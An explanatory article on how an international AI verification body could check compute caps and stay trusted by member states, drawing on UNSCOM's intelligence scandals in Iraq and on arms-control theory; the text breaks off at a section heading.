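# Keeping an international AI verification body trusted when member states want its data

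## What an AI verification body would do, and why trust in it is a problem

An AI verification body would be an international organisation that checks whether states keep an agreement on artificial intelligence and reports what it finds. The closest existing models are arms inspectorates such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors account for nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build weapons with it. No AI verification body exists as of December 2026, but several heads of government have asked UN members to consider one, and researchers have sketched how its inspectors could work.

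Most of that research is about whether the checking is technically possible. Trust is a separate problem that better instruments do not solve. Inspectors have to learn a good deal about a state's AI industry to check it, and the governments that fund the body, vote on its board and lend it staff would probably include the rivals that most want that information. The inspected state, meaning the one whose sites, records or models are checked, will give inspectors access only if it expects them to keep what they learn confidential. The other members also have to believe the body's reports before they will act on them.

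### What there is to check

The simplest commitment to check is a declaration of how many AI chips a state has and where they are, which a treaty could require. Training and running advanced AI models takes large numbers of these specialised processors, most of them in data centres. Inspectors would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records and count chips on site.

A stricter treaty could cap compute, the processing power a developer uses to train or run a model. A cap on training compute limits the number of arithmetic operations in one training run, the weeks or months in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. States could also promise that developers will put models through agreed safety tests before release. Inspectors would then either run the tests themselves or confirm that the tests took place and that the developer reported the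 results honestly.

The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of scientists whose views do not bind the UN, has assessed which of these checks are practical. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a summary of the board's brief, the near-term candidates are the amount and allocation of compute, the origin of training data, the location of training sites and adherence to safety protocols. The board rates compute among the most promising because it is physical, expensive and hard to hide, and because a handful of manufacturers supply the hardware. It is much less hopeful about verifying capabilities, because developers themselves struggle to predict what their models can do, and methods for reading a model's inner workings are still too immature to settle the question. An inspector can therefore confirm that a model passed a test, but cannot rule out a dangerous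 ability that the test missed.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe combines narrow-purpose monitoring hardware inside data centres with a separate data centre that all sides have checked, where software can process secret records without exposing them. They are less optimistic about AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules.

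### A running example: one data centre under a cap

Suppose that a treaty caps training compute at 10²⁷ operations per run, and inspectors must confirm that one large data centre kept to the cap. A private company operates the site and has declared 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice, the chips average 40 per cent of that speed. Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed in use, and the duration. The site therefore performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and a single run using every chip would reach the cap after about 290 days.

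The company could misreport any term in that product. If the building holds 150,000 chips, the run reaches the cap after about 193 days, and the company could train for three more months while its declared figures still put it below the cap. The inspectors also have to know what the chips were doing, since a data centre that spends half its time answering users' questions has used only half its compute for training. And they have to know whether the run continued elsewhere. A company could train a model to just below the cap at this site and then continue at another, perhaps in another country, and nothing inside the first building would show a breach.

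*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a similar case between the United States and China. Its proposal is milder than a cap, because large runs stay legal as long as the developer declares them and accepts monitoring. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrowly specified records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence pointed to a breach, the secretariat would request managed access. This is an inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or fixing the inspectors' route. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. The same steps would work for the capped data centre.

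Verification would not produce certainty, so governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Neither figure came from a technical calculation. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have offered reassurance, but also openings for spies. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspection.

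### The political position in late 2026

The clearest call for an AI verification body is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president posted on 21 September. In it, leaders and ministers asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross thresholds of capability. ("Frontier" models are the most capable of their day.) By the next day the signatories represented 21 countries and the European Commission, with Germany, Canada, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Agreeing to "explore" an institution commits states to little, and the United States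 and China, whose data centres matter most, had not agreed even to that.

Washington and Beijing made a narrower arrangement of their own the same week, during Xi Jinping's state visit. They set up a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the name both leaders agreed to use for AI. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet left "incident" undefined. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the dialogue in a one-page statement that, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), gave few details.

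Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention the military pledge. Neither account mentions any means of verification. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

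Three of the September absentees, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, have moved a little. On 9 November they signed a declaration in Paris with six other governments and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the version posted by the Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The version posted by Canada's prime minister, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists fewer governments and omits the word "verification" from that sentence. Neither version creates an inspectorate, and both leave oversight to national authorities, with help from independent evaluators.

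UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November, when he urged member states at a summit in Barbados to draw up a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states need common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A treaty with a compute cap is still some way off, and governments have not decided whether one central body or a looser arrangement should do the checking.

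### Four inspectorates with a record

Evidence about trust has to come from older bodies. The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and oversee their destruction. Until it closed in 1999, UNSCOM relied heavily on secondment, in which governments lend staff and keep paying them.

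The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, uses inspections and accounting, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors worked alongside the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in Iraq and have worked for decades on disputed nuclear programmes in Iran and North Korea.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has overseen the global ban on chemical weapons since 1997 by watching states destroy their declared stockpiles and visiting industrial plants. In Syria, its investigators also examined reported chemical attacks and, in some cases, named the side responsible.

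The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of stations that detect the shock waves, sounds and radioactive traces of nuclear explosions, and offers the data to all its member states. The treaty has never entered into force, so the organisation still works as a preparatory commission and cannot yet send inspectors to a suspected test site.

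### Three ways to lose trust

An inspectorate loses trust when its data passes to a member state. At the capped data centre, an inspector on loan from a rival government might note the chip types, the cooling layout and the position of the guards, and report them to that government. The body's verdict on the cap could still be correct, but the inspected state would be harmed because it let inspectors in to check the cap and a rival used the visit to gather intelligence. UNSCOM is the main historical case.

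Members also lose trust in the body when its evidence turns out to be false, even if its staff are honest. The company might doctor its logs so that an illegal run looks legal, or a hostile government might give the inspectors forged records of a run that never happened. Before the Iraq war of 2003, the IAEA found that documents governments had given it about Iraqi uranium purchases were forged. An inspectorate that misses a forgery misleads every member that relies on its report, and members will then doubt its earlier findings as well.

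Members may also distrust the body if its findings look partisan. Even when inspectors have kept every secret and authenticated every record, some members may believe that the leadership softened or sharpened the conclusion to please a powerful government. The appearance of bias itself damages trust, because most members cannot repeat the inspection to check the findings. The OPCW's reports on Syria faced this accusation, and Russia and Syria rejected conclusions that most Western governments accepted.

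Measures that prevent leaks can conflict with those that guard against charges of bias. If the inspectors at the data centre keep the chip logs inside the body, they reduce the risk of a leak, but other members can't check the verdict, which makes a charge of bias harder to answer. If they share the logs with everyone, any member can check the verdict but can also use the logs to study the site. Daley makes a related argument about AI verification in general: each added measure of assurance may expose something of strategic value, but limiting exposure leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand still more access.

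### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The older cases are evidence only by imperfect analogy. Iraq accepted UNSCOM under the terms of a ceasefire. Nobody could impose inspectors on the United States or China this way, so an AI body would be less likely to survive a scandal, because a powerful member that felt betrayed could leave. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity, since each side could destroy the other and both knew it. A state that expects to gain a lasting lead by winning an AI race doesn't have that reason for restraint, and verification cannot supply one.

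AI secrets are also digital. The most valuable is usually a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Copying is harder to notice than a theft of plutonium, which an inspector can detect from a shortfall in the accounts, because the original file stays in place. A government that learns how a rival's centrifuges work still needs years of engineering to build its own, while a government with copied weights needs only enough chips to run them. The risk is lower when inspectors count chips, which they can do without access to the weights, than when they run a safety test, which requires at least some access to the model.

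Private companies hold most of these secrets. A treaty binds states, so the government of the inspected state would have to compel a company to admit foreign inspectors, and that company worries about domestic competitors as well as foreign governments. The OPCW is a better guide to this problem than the IAEA's work on state weapons programmes, because its inspectors routinely visit privately owned chemical plants. But an AI company has more to lose from a leak than a chemical plant does, because its weights would give a rival the finished product, while a chemical plant's trade secret usually reveals only one step in a process.

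## What the body would know, and why members would want it

Inspectors who checked the capped data centre thoroughly would learn far more than whether it kept to the cap. Satellites already show some of this information, but other parts, such as the model weights, could be worth more to a rival than the building and its equipment.

### What there is to learn in one data centre

The table lists what inspectors could learn and who is most likely to want each item. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by designing a weapon or breaking into computer networks.

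| What inspectors could learn | Who would want it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Location and floor plan | Military planners, saboteurs | Air strikes, break-ins |
| Power and cooling | Military planners, hackers | Finding the equipment whose loss would stop the site |
| Number and type of chips | Sanctions officials, intelligence agencies | Tracing restricted imports; estimating how large a model the site could train |
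| Workload logs | Intelligence agencies, competing cloud companies | Predicting when a new model is due; identifying customers |
| Training code | Rival AI developers | Building better models with the same chips |
| Model weights | Rival developers, governments, criminals | Running the model without paying to train it |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Armed forces, trade regulators | Judging a rival's strength; keeping its products out of a market |
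| Security flaws | Spies, criminals | Stealing everything else in this table |

How much of this inspectors learn depends on how they inspect. Walking through the halls is among the least revealing methods. Harack and colleagues argue that inspectors using only their own senses would see the layout, the hardware and the connections between machines, which is roughly what they are there to check. Satellites already show rivals a site's approximate size, so a state loses nothing by revealing it to inspectors.

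That reasoning is weaker for military sites. An army that depends on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all of them are, and the same authors advise governments to keep AI hardware away from secret military equipment. Even at a civilian site, a floor plan can show what a satellite cannot, such as which room holds the electrical switchgear. After the American and British air strikes on Iraq in 1998, critics alleged that inspection data had been used to choose targets.

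Counting a country's chips can also produce evidence about trade. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who count the chips in a building and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and an inventory of chip types from one of them would show customs officials where the restrictions had failed. Serial numbers might lead them to the seller. A government that had bought restricted chips would have a reason to refuse a count even if it was keeping to the cap.

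To learn what the chips were doing, inspectors need more intrusive methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A power meter reveals fairly little. A rival with its readings could probably see when a large job began and ended, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably identify the type of job if the operator tried to disguise it.

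A network tap could reveal code, weights and users' messages, since all three can pass between chips. Baker and colleagues write that taps and on-chip features could give a complete view of the code the chips run and the data they exchange. They propose analysing this material confidentially, and warn that without such limits verification could expose secrets and concentrate power in whoever holds them. Inspectors who interview engineers learn who knows what, and an intelligence agency could use that information to choose whom to recruit.

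Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results. They would need the original code and data, and probably saved copies of the weights. Some of the best evidence of whether a company kept to the cap would therefore come from its most valuable files. A cap would make the training code even more valuable, because developers who cannot add compute must compete by getting more ability from each operation.

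Safety tests raise the same difficulty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that the tests may require access to the weights themselves. The scores are sensitive as well. Scher and Thiergart suggest that one reason for states to test each other's models is to check that capabilities are advancing slowly. An intelligence agency would want to know the same thing about a rival. A high score could alarm other governments, and a low one could reveal that the state is weaker than it pretends.

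The record of security flaws may be the most dangerous file the body holds. Under Belfield's proposals, developers would tell their governments how they protect their sites and models. In 2024, by his account, no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a capable foreign government. An international body that collected these reports from every large site would have a record of weak points across the whole industry.

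### Why inspection can rule out an agreement

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why this exposure matters so much. The two political scientists begin with a puzzle. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, although agreed limits could often leave both sides with the same balance of power at lower cost. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman find that insufficient, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. They locate the obstacle in the other things inspectors would see, and their argument has six steps:

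1. Both sides would prefer a limit to the cost of an arms race or a war.
2. Each could also gain by cheating in secret, so the other will sign only if it has a good enough chance of detecting a breach. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
3. Satellites and spies cannot see enough of some activities, so the state under suspicion has to open its sites.
4. Access that exposes cheating also exposes other things, such as the weak points of a base, which would help the inspecting side in a conflict.
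5. The inspecting side cannot make a binding promise to ignore that advantage. There is therefore a limit to how much access a state can safely give, which is the security requirement.
6. If catching cheats takes more access than a state can safely give, no agreement will satisfy both sides.

They put the transparency requirement in a formula. A state will keep to the agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

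The right side is the temptation to cheat. It equals the chance λ that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, multiplied by how much better off the cheater would be once armed (W) than if the agreement collapsed (V), minus the cost of the effort (k). The left side is what the cheater stands to lose, the chance of exposure multiplied by the surplus the agreement creates (S). The symbol τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the future.

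The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could keep adding access until detection was likely enough to deter cheating. In an online appendix, they extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

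The formula assumes that a successful cheat always comes to light, because a newly armed state wants its rivals to know. This assumption suits AI badly, since a government that had secretly trained a powerful model might prefer to use it quietly, for spying or research. Monitoring alone would then have to expose the breach, so the agreement would need a higher τ, and therefore more access, than the formula implies.

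The historical evidence comes mainly from archives and memoirs. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far some stocks of war material had run down. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could watch under construction. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones.

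Iraq is the hardest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the programmes and protecting Saddam's life. Inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning how Saddam was protected, while Washington was trying to overthrow him.

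These records are good evidence that officials weighed secrecy against verification, but weaker evidence that this trade-off decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and avoided the 2003 war, but nobody can test that claim.

Coe and Vaynman propose an independent inspectorate as one remedy. It could go wherever it needed to and tell the other states only whether the inspected state had complied. In principle this would remove the trade-off entirely, but they add that in practice each state must believe that the inspectorate would report any breach it found and that no rival had penetrated it.

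### Whether AI is one of the hard cases

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, extended the argument in 2023 by asking why states have managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses and not others. They pointed to two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors need to see more. The second is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. The more widely it is used, the more inspectors learn by accident.

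Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies this way. Five were both widespread and hard to sort into military and civilian uses: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and satellites and other spacecraft since about 1970. Of the five, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But it is separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspectors learn little about anything else, and states have accepted intrusive visits. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the five. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess.

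The prediction is plausible for AI in general. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and an inspector may not be able to tell which from the code. A compute cap is a more favourable case because inspectors only have to add up operations, without separating military from civilian use. The 24 technologies also leave out components such as microprocessors, so the historical pattern is not a direct test of limits on chips.

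The scale of AI training also makes the count easier. Harack and colleagues point out that someone could build a cyber weapon on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware, whereas in 2025 even a middling AI system cost at least tens of millions of dollars to train. Mixed workloads and training runs split between sites would still complicate the count.

The second property remains a problem. A commercial data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency from the same halls, and a network tap could pick up traffic from all of them. Harack and colleagues object that Vaynman and Volpe did not consider techniques that check a computation without exposing it. The objection is fair, but many of those techniques are unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the chip-based and network-based methods until researchers have done substantially more work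 on them.

A compute cap therefore looks closer to past limits on combat aircraft and armoured vehicles. These weapons are widespread but fairly easy to recognise, and states agreed to limit them while keeping inspections narrow.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gains 6 points by breaking the compute cap if inspectors miss it and loses 4 if they catch it. If x is the chance of detection, the expected value of cheating is 6(1 − x) − 4x, or 6 − 10x. This falls to zero at x = 0.6, so inspectors need at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a breach to remove the expected gain from cheating.

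Suppose also that the agreement is worth 5 points to each side. If inspectors had enough access to make detection certain, and rivals learned everything the inspectors saw, the inspected state would lose 12 points. If rivals learn only a share s of it, and exposure rises in proportion to detection, the loss is 12sx. The state will sign only if that loss is no more than 5, so x can be no higher than 5 ÷ (12s).

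| Share reaching rivals (s) | Highest x the inspected state accepts | Values of x that work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | None |
| 0.7 | just under 0.6 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.6 to 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

If everything the inspectorate learns leaks, the state refuses any inspection good enough to deter cheating, but if half leaks, an agreement is possible. The threshold is a leaked share of about 0.69. The cap, the chips and the instruments are the same in every row, so an inspectorate that leaks less can make an agreement possible without any advance in technology.

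The other kind of trust enters the calculation separately. Suppose members believe the body would report only 80 per cent of the breaches it found, because its leaders might protect a powerful government. Inspectors would then have to find 75 per cent of breaches to bring the effective chance of exposure to 60 per cent. With s at 0.5, an agreement is still possible, but only if inspectors find between 75 and 83 per cent of breaches. If members expect the body to report 70 per cent, the required detection rate rises to 86 per cent, which is above that upper limit, so no agreement is possible.

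Equal stakes are the least realistic assumption. A country with the leading AI companies has more secrets to protect, so it might lose 18 points from full exposure instead of 12. At s = 0.5 it would accept at most a 56 per cent chance of detection and would refuse to sign, while a country that is behind would still be willing. The leader may also value the agreement at less than 5, especially if it expects the kind of lasting lead that Daley describes.

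The harm from exposure may not rise smoothly with the amount exposed, either. Half of a site's maintenance records may be worth about half as much as all of them, but losing the weights is all or nothing. For the most valuable files, s is better treated as the chance of a single disastrous theft. A government might refuse that risk even if the average loss looked acceptable.

The figure of 12 doesn't stay fixed, either. Better inspection methods can lower it, as the missile sensor did in 1987, and better analysis can raise it. Daley warns that improved AI tools will help inspectors detect breaches but also help rivals infer secrets from the same data. Power readings that looked harmless when a company handed them over might reveal a good deal a few years later, if the body had kept them.

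The calculation also treats s as known, but nobody can observe it directly, so governments have to estimate it from the body's rules, staff and record. Suppose the true share is 0.3, low enough for an agreement at any level of inspection, but the inspected state fears it is 0.8. That state will accept no more than a 52 per cent chance of detection, and the talks will fail even though the body deserved its trust. A single proven leak could be enough to raise a state's estimate from 0.3 to 0.8.

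## Independence: how intelligence work damaged the UN inspectors in Iraq

A verification body is independent if no government directs its staff, its equipment or the purposes of its work. It can lose its independence in any one of these respects while keeping it in the others. Inspectors may take orders from the ministry that pays their salaries, a borrowed device may do something the inspectors never asked for, and an honest inspection can still serve one member's private aims if that member sees the results first.

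UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq, had problems with both actual and perceived independence. The two can differ. Inspectors loyal to their organization can look like agents of the country that supplies their aircraft, and a foreign intelligence service can penetrate a body that everyone believes is independent. A lack of actual independence can make an inspection more harmful to the inspected state, and that state may refuse to admit inspectors it doesn't see as independent.

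### An inspectorate on loan

The Security Council created UNSCOM in a hurry, without an approved budget, and many of its members expected the work to take about a year. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by the body that later replaced UNSCOM, governments seconded almost all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspectors, and donated vehicles and six helicopters with crews. The United States provided a U-2 spy plane, which flew in UN colours. Member states supplied nearly all the satellite photographs, along with their own interpretations of them.

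UNSCOM relied on help from a member state even for its encryption. It accepted that a few technically advanced countries could probably decode its messages, since its priority was to stop Iraq from listening. From 1996 it received 0.8 per cent of the revenue from Iraq's permitted oil sales and could pay for some of what it had previously borrowed, but it still relied mainly on seconded staff.

Other governments besides the United States also had intelligence officers on the teams. According to TIME, at least 40 other countries contributed to UNSCOM, and Russia sent a senior KGB officer. But American technology was the hardest to replace. Weiner (1999) described UNSCOM in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* as the first international intelligence service, with the United States as its main supplier of spying equipment.

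Secondment had advantages. In the early years, many governments sent their best specialists at no cost to the UN. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, argued in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) that borrowing staff also spared the UN a permanent bureaucracy, and that borrowed inspectors had the same contractual duties as other UN field staff. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reports that they also signed a pledge never to reveal their findings to their governments. The pledge did not change who paid them or where they would work next. Hans Blix, who led the successor body, said in an interview summarised by RFE/RL (2000) that UNSCOM's staff had remained under their governments' control, or had at least felt loyal to them.

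### Listening to Iraqi radio

In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons programmes. The units that hid the material also guarded Saddam, and they used the same coded radio frequencies for both tasks. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer working for UNSCOM, asked Israeli intelligence for scanners that could pick up this traffic. Ekeus approved the plan in 1996.

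A Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying*, explains how the operation worked. Inspectors carried commercial scanners and digital recorders around Iraq, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States, where analysts decoded and translated them. The recordings included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide material, but the translations came too late to help on the day and were useful mainly for learning how Iraq concealed material. Ekeus told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that the search for weapons might also yield information about Saddam's whereabouts.

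In March 1998 the United States took over and replaced the portable scanners with automatic devices, which sent the traffic by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The Americans allowed only two people at UNSCOM to see the results: Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. The NSA gave them partial transcripts, whereas the Israelis had supplied complete ones. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to banned weapons. They kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise Saddam's government.

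UNSCOM had no independent way to check what the United States was withholding. At one point its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit Fort Meade and look at the raw material.

The reasons for the takeover are disputed. Officials told TIME that the inspectors would be in danger if Iraq caught them with the scanners, and that British analysts were tired of recordings that were 99 per cent useless. Ritter told Lynch that the United States had pushed Britain and Israel out to gain sole control, and had still not briefed UNSCOM when he resigned that August. American officials replied that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM. Ritter was not a neutral witness, since the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel.

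Whichever account is right, UNSCOM had lost control of its own operation. In 1996 its inspectors collected the recordings and several governments decoded them. By mid-1998 one government collected, decoded and selected them. No inspector had to break the confidentiality pledge for this to happen.

### Hidden antennas in the video system

The other eavesdropping operation was more serious, if the reports are accurate. In 1996 UNSCOM began transmitting pictures from its cameras in Iraqi factories to its Baghdad headquarters. On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported that the American technicians who installed the transmitters had hidden antennas in them. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to Springer's summary of the report in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The newspaper also reported that at least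 two other technicians, on loan to run the cameras, worked for the CIA.

| | Radio interception | Video relay |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1996 to December 1998 | From 1996, reportedly for three years |
| Iraqi traffic | Coded radio of the units hiding weapons and guarding Saddam | Microwave links between military commanders and their forces |
| UNSCOM's role | Its chairman approved the operation | Reportedly none, and its leaders denied knowing of it |
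| Benefit to UNSCOM | Some knowledge of how Iraq hid material | Reportedly none |
| Evidence | American officials confirmed it | Unnamed US government employees and documents |

The White House did not confirm the video operation. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a spokesman, David Leavy, who acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and said that everything it did was to support the search for weapons. He would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing about the operation. Their denials are not evidence against it, because an operation hidden from UNSCOM would have been hidden from them too.

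The denials about the radio operation were harder to interpret. When the Washington Post and the Boston Globe broke the story on 6 January 1999, Annan's spokesman said that the UN had "only rumours" and no evidence. His statement, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), also pointed out that Annan did not supervise UNSCOM and could not see classified American material. Butler said that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody.

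Lippman and Goshko (1999) noted in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that the American denial was narrower. Officials said they had never worked with UNSCOM for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi government. The denial did not address whether a search for weapons had also produced information useful for undermining it. A day later, officials confirmed the interception and said Washington had kept some of the results.

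### Whether inspection data guided the bombs

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days from 16 December 1998, the day the inspectors left. William Arkin, a defence analyst, claimed in the Washington Post that target planners had based the folders used by pilots and missile crews on those UNSCOM had put together for each building it meant to inspect.

His evidence was the target list and conversations with almost a dozen officers and analysts, most of whom he did not name. Of the 100 targets, 49 belonged to the government, including palaces, secret police offices and the barracks of individual guard battalions. Another 35 were air defences, and only 13 were connected with chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. Sites related to Saddam's personal protection made up a fifth of the 1998 list, whereas American planners had struck two such sites in 1991.

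The list shows that the planners knew a great deal, but not where they got the information. They also had satellites, defectors and years of their own surveillance. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the January newspaper reports said that UNSCOM's work had helped Washington choose targets, but Lynch wrote in the Globe that this was unclear. A senior intelligence official told TIME that the intercepts had "helped us only moderately".

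An admission of even moderate help would hardly reassure an inspected state. Arkin's claim about the folders would also apply to a body that never eavesdropped, since any inspectorate has to prepare such files before a visit.

### Whether the spying ended UNSCOM

The revelations of espionage cannot have caused the breakdown in UNSCOM's inspections, because the first detailed newspaper reports appeared three weeks after the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Iraq had already stopped inspections on 5 August and banned the routine monitoring of known sites on 31 October. Many accounts treat the espionage as the cause of UNSCOM's collapse, but these dates do not fit that explanation well.

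Suspicion of spying could have contributed to Iraq's earlier obstruction. Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of working for American intelligence and had banned American inspectors for a period. Iraqi officers used code words on the radio, perhaps because they suspected someone was listening. But Iraq had been obstructing inspectors since 1991, five years before any of them carried a radio scanner. It had also destroyed weapons and records in secret, which made its later declarations almost impossible to prove. By 1998 it was also disputing many other matters, including laboratory findings of nerve agent, and often complained that inspectors would always ask for more, so that sanctions would never end.

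The Security Council had also split. The United States and Britain wanted Iraq fully disarmed before they would lift sanctions, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring. Paul Hatt, a British defence official and former UNSCOM commissioner (an advisory role), wrote in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (Hatt 2001) that UNSCOM worked less and less well once the Council showed its divisions. Ekeus told Arms Control Today that the loss of political backing was the only reason UNSCOM failed. Both men had reputations to protect, and Ekeus's "only" is too strong, but the chronology supports their main point.

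The revelations probably did more to keep UNSCOM from returning. Russia was already calling for its abolition. Butler, who had critics on the Council before the story broke, announced on 4 February 1999 that he would not seek another term. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and Iraq did not admit inspectors again until November 2002.

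Some American officials blamed the January leaks on Annan's staff, who they said wanted to get rid of Butler. Annan denied pressing Butler to resign. If the officials were right, the leaks were partly an attempt to gain advantage in the Council's existing quarrel. That was possible only because Washington had in fact used an inspection to gather intelligence for itself.

### The case for accepting the help

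UNSCOM's defenders argue that inspectors could not have found hidden weapons without national intelligence. A former team leader told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that American agencies had given raw intelligence to people without security clearances, and that this relationship had "made this whole operation work". The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) attributed the inspectors' successes to defectors' tips and satellite photographs. The White House also pointed out in 1999 that the Security Council had passed resolutions telling member states to assist UNSCOM.

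This defence is convincing for tips and photographs, which inspectors could check by visiting a site, but weaker for the radio operation. The recordings helped UNSCOM understand how Iraq hid things, but the operation began in 1996, after Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes. There was less to find than the inspectors believed, although they had no way of knowing that. After March 1998, the arrangement could have helped UNSCOM for only five months before Iraq stopped the inspections, and during that time Washington controlled what UNSCOM saw.

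The defence that the inspectorate needed help does not cover the video operation, which the inspectorate did not know about and received nothing from.

### What the UN changed

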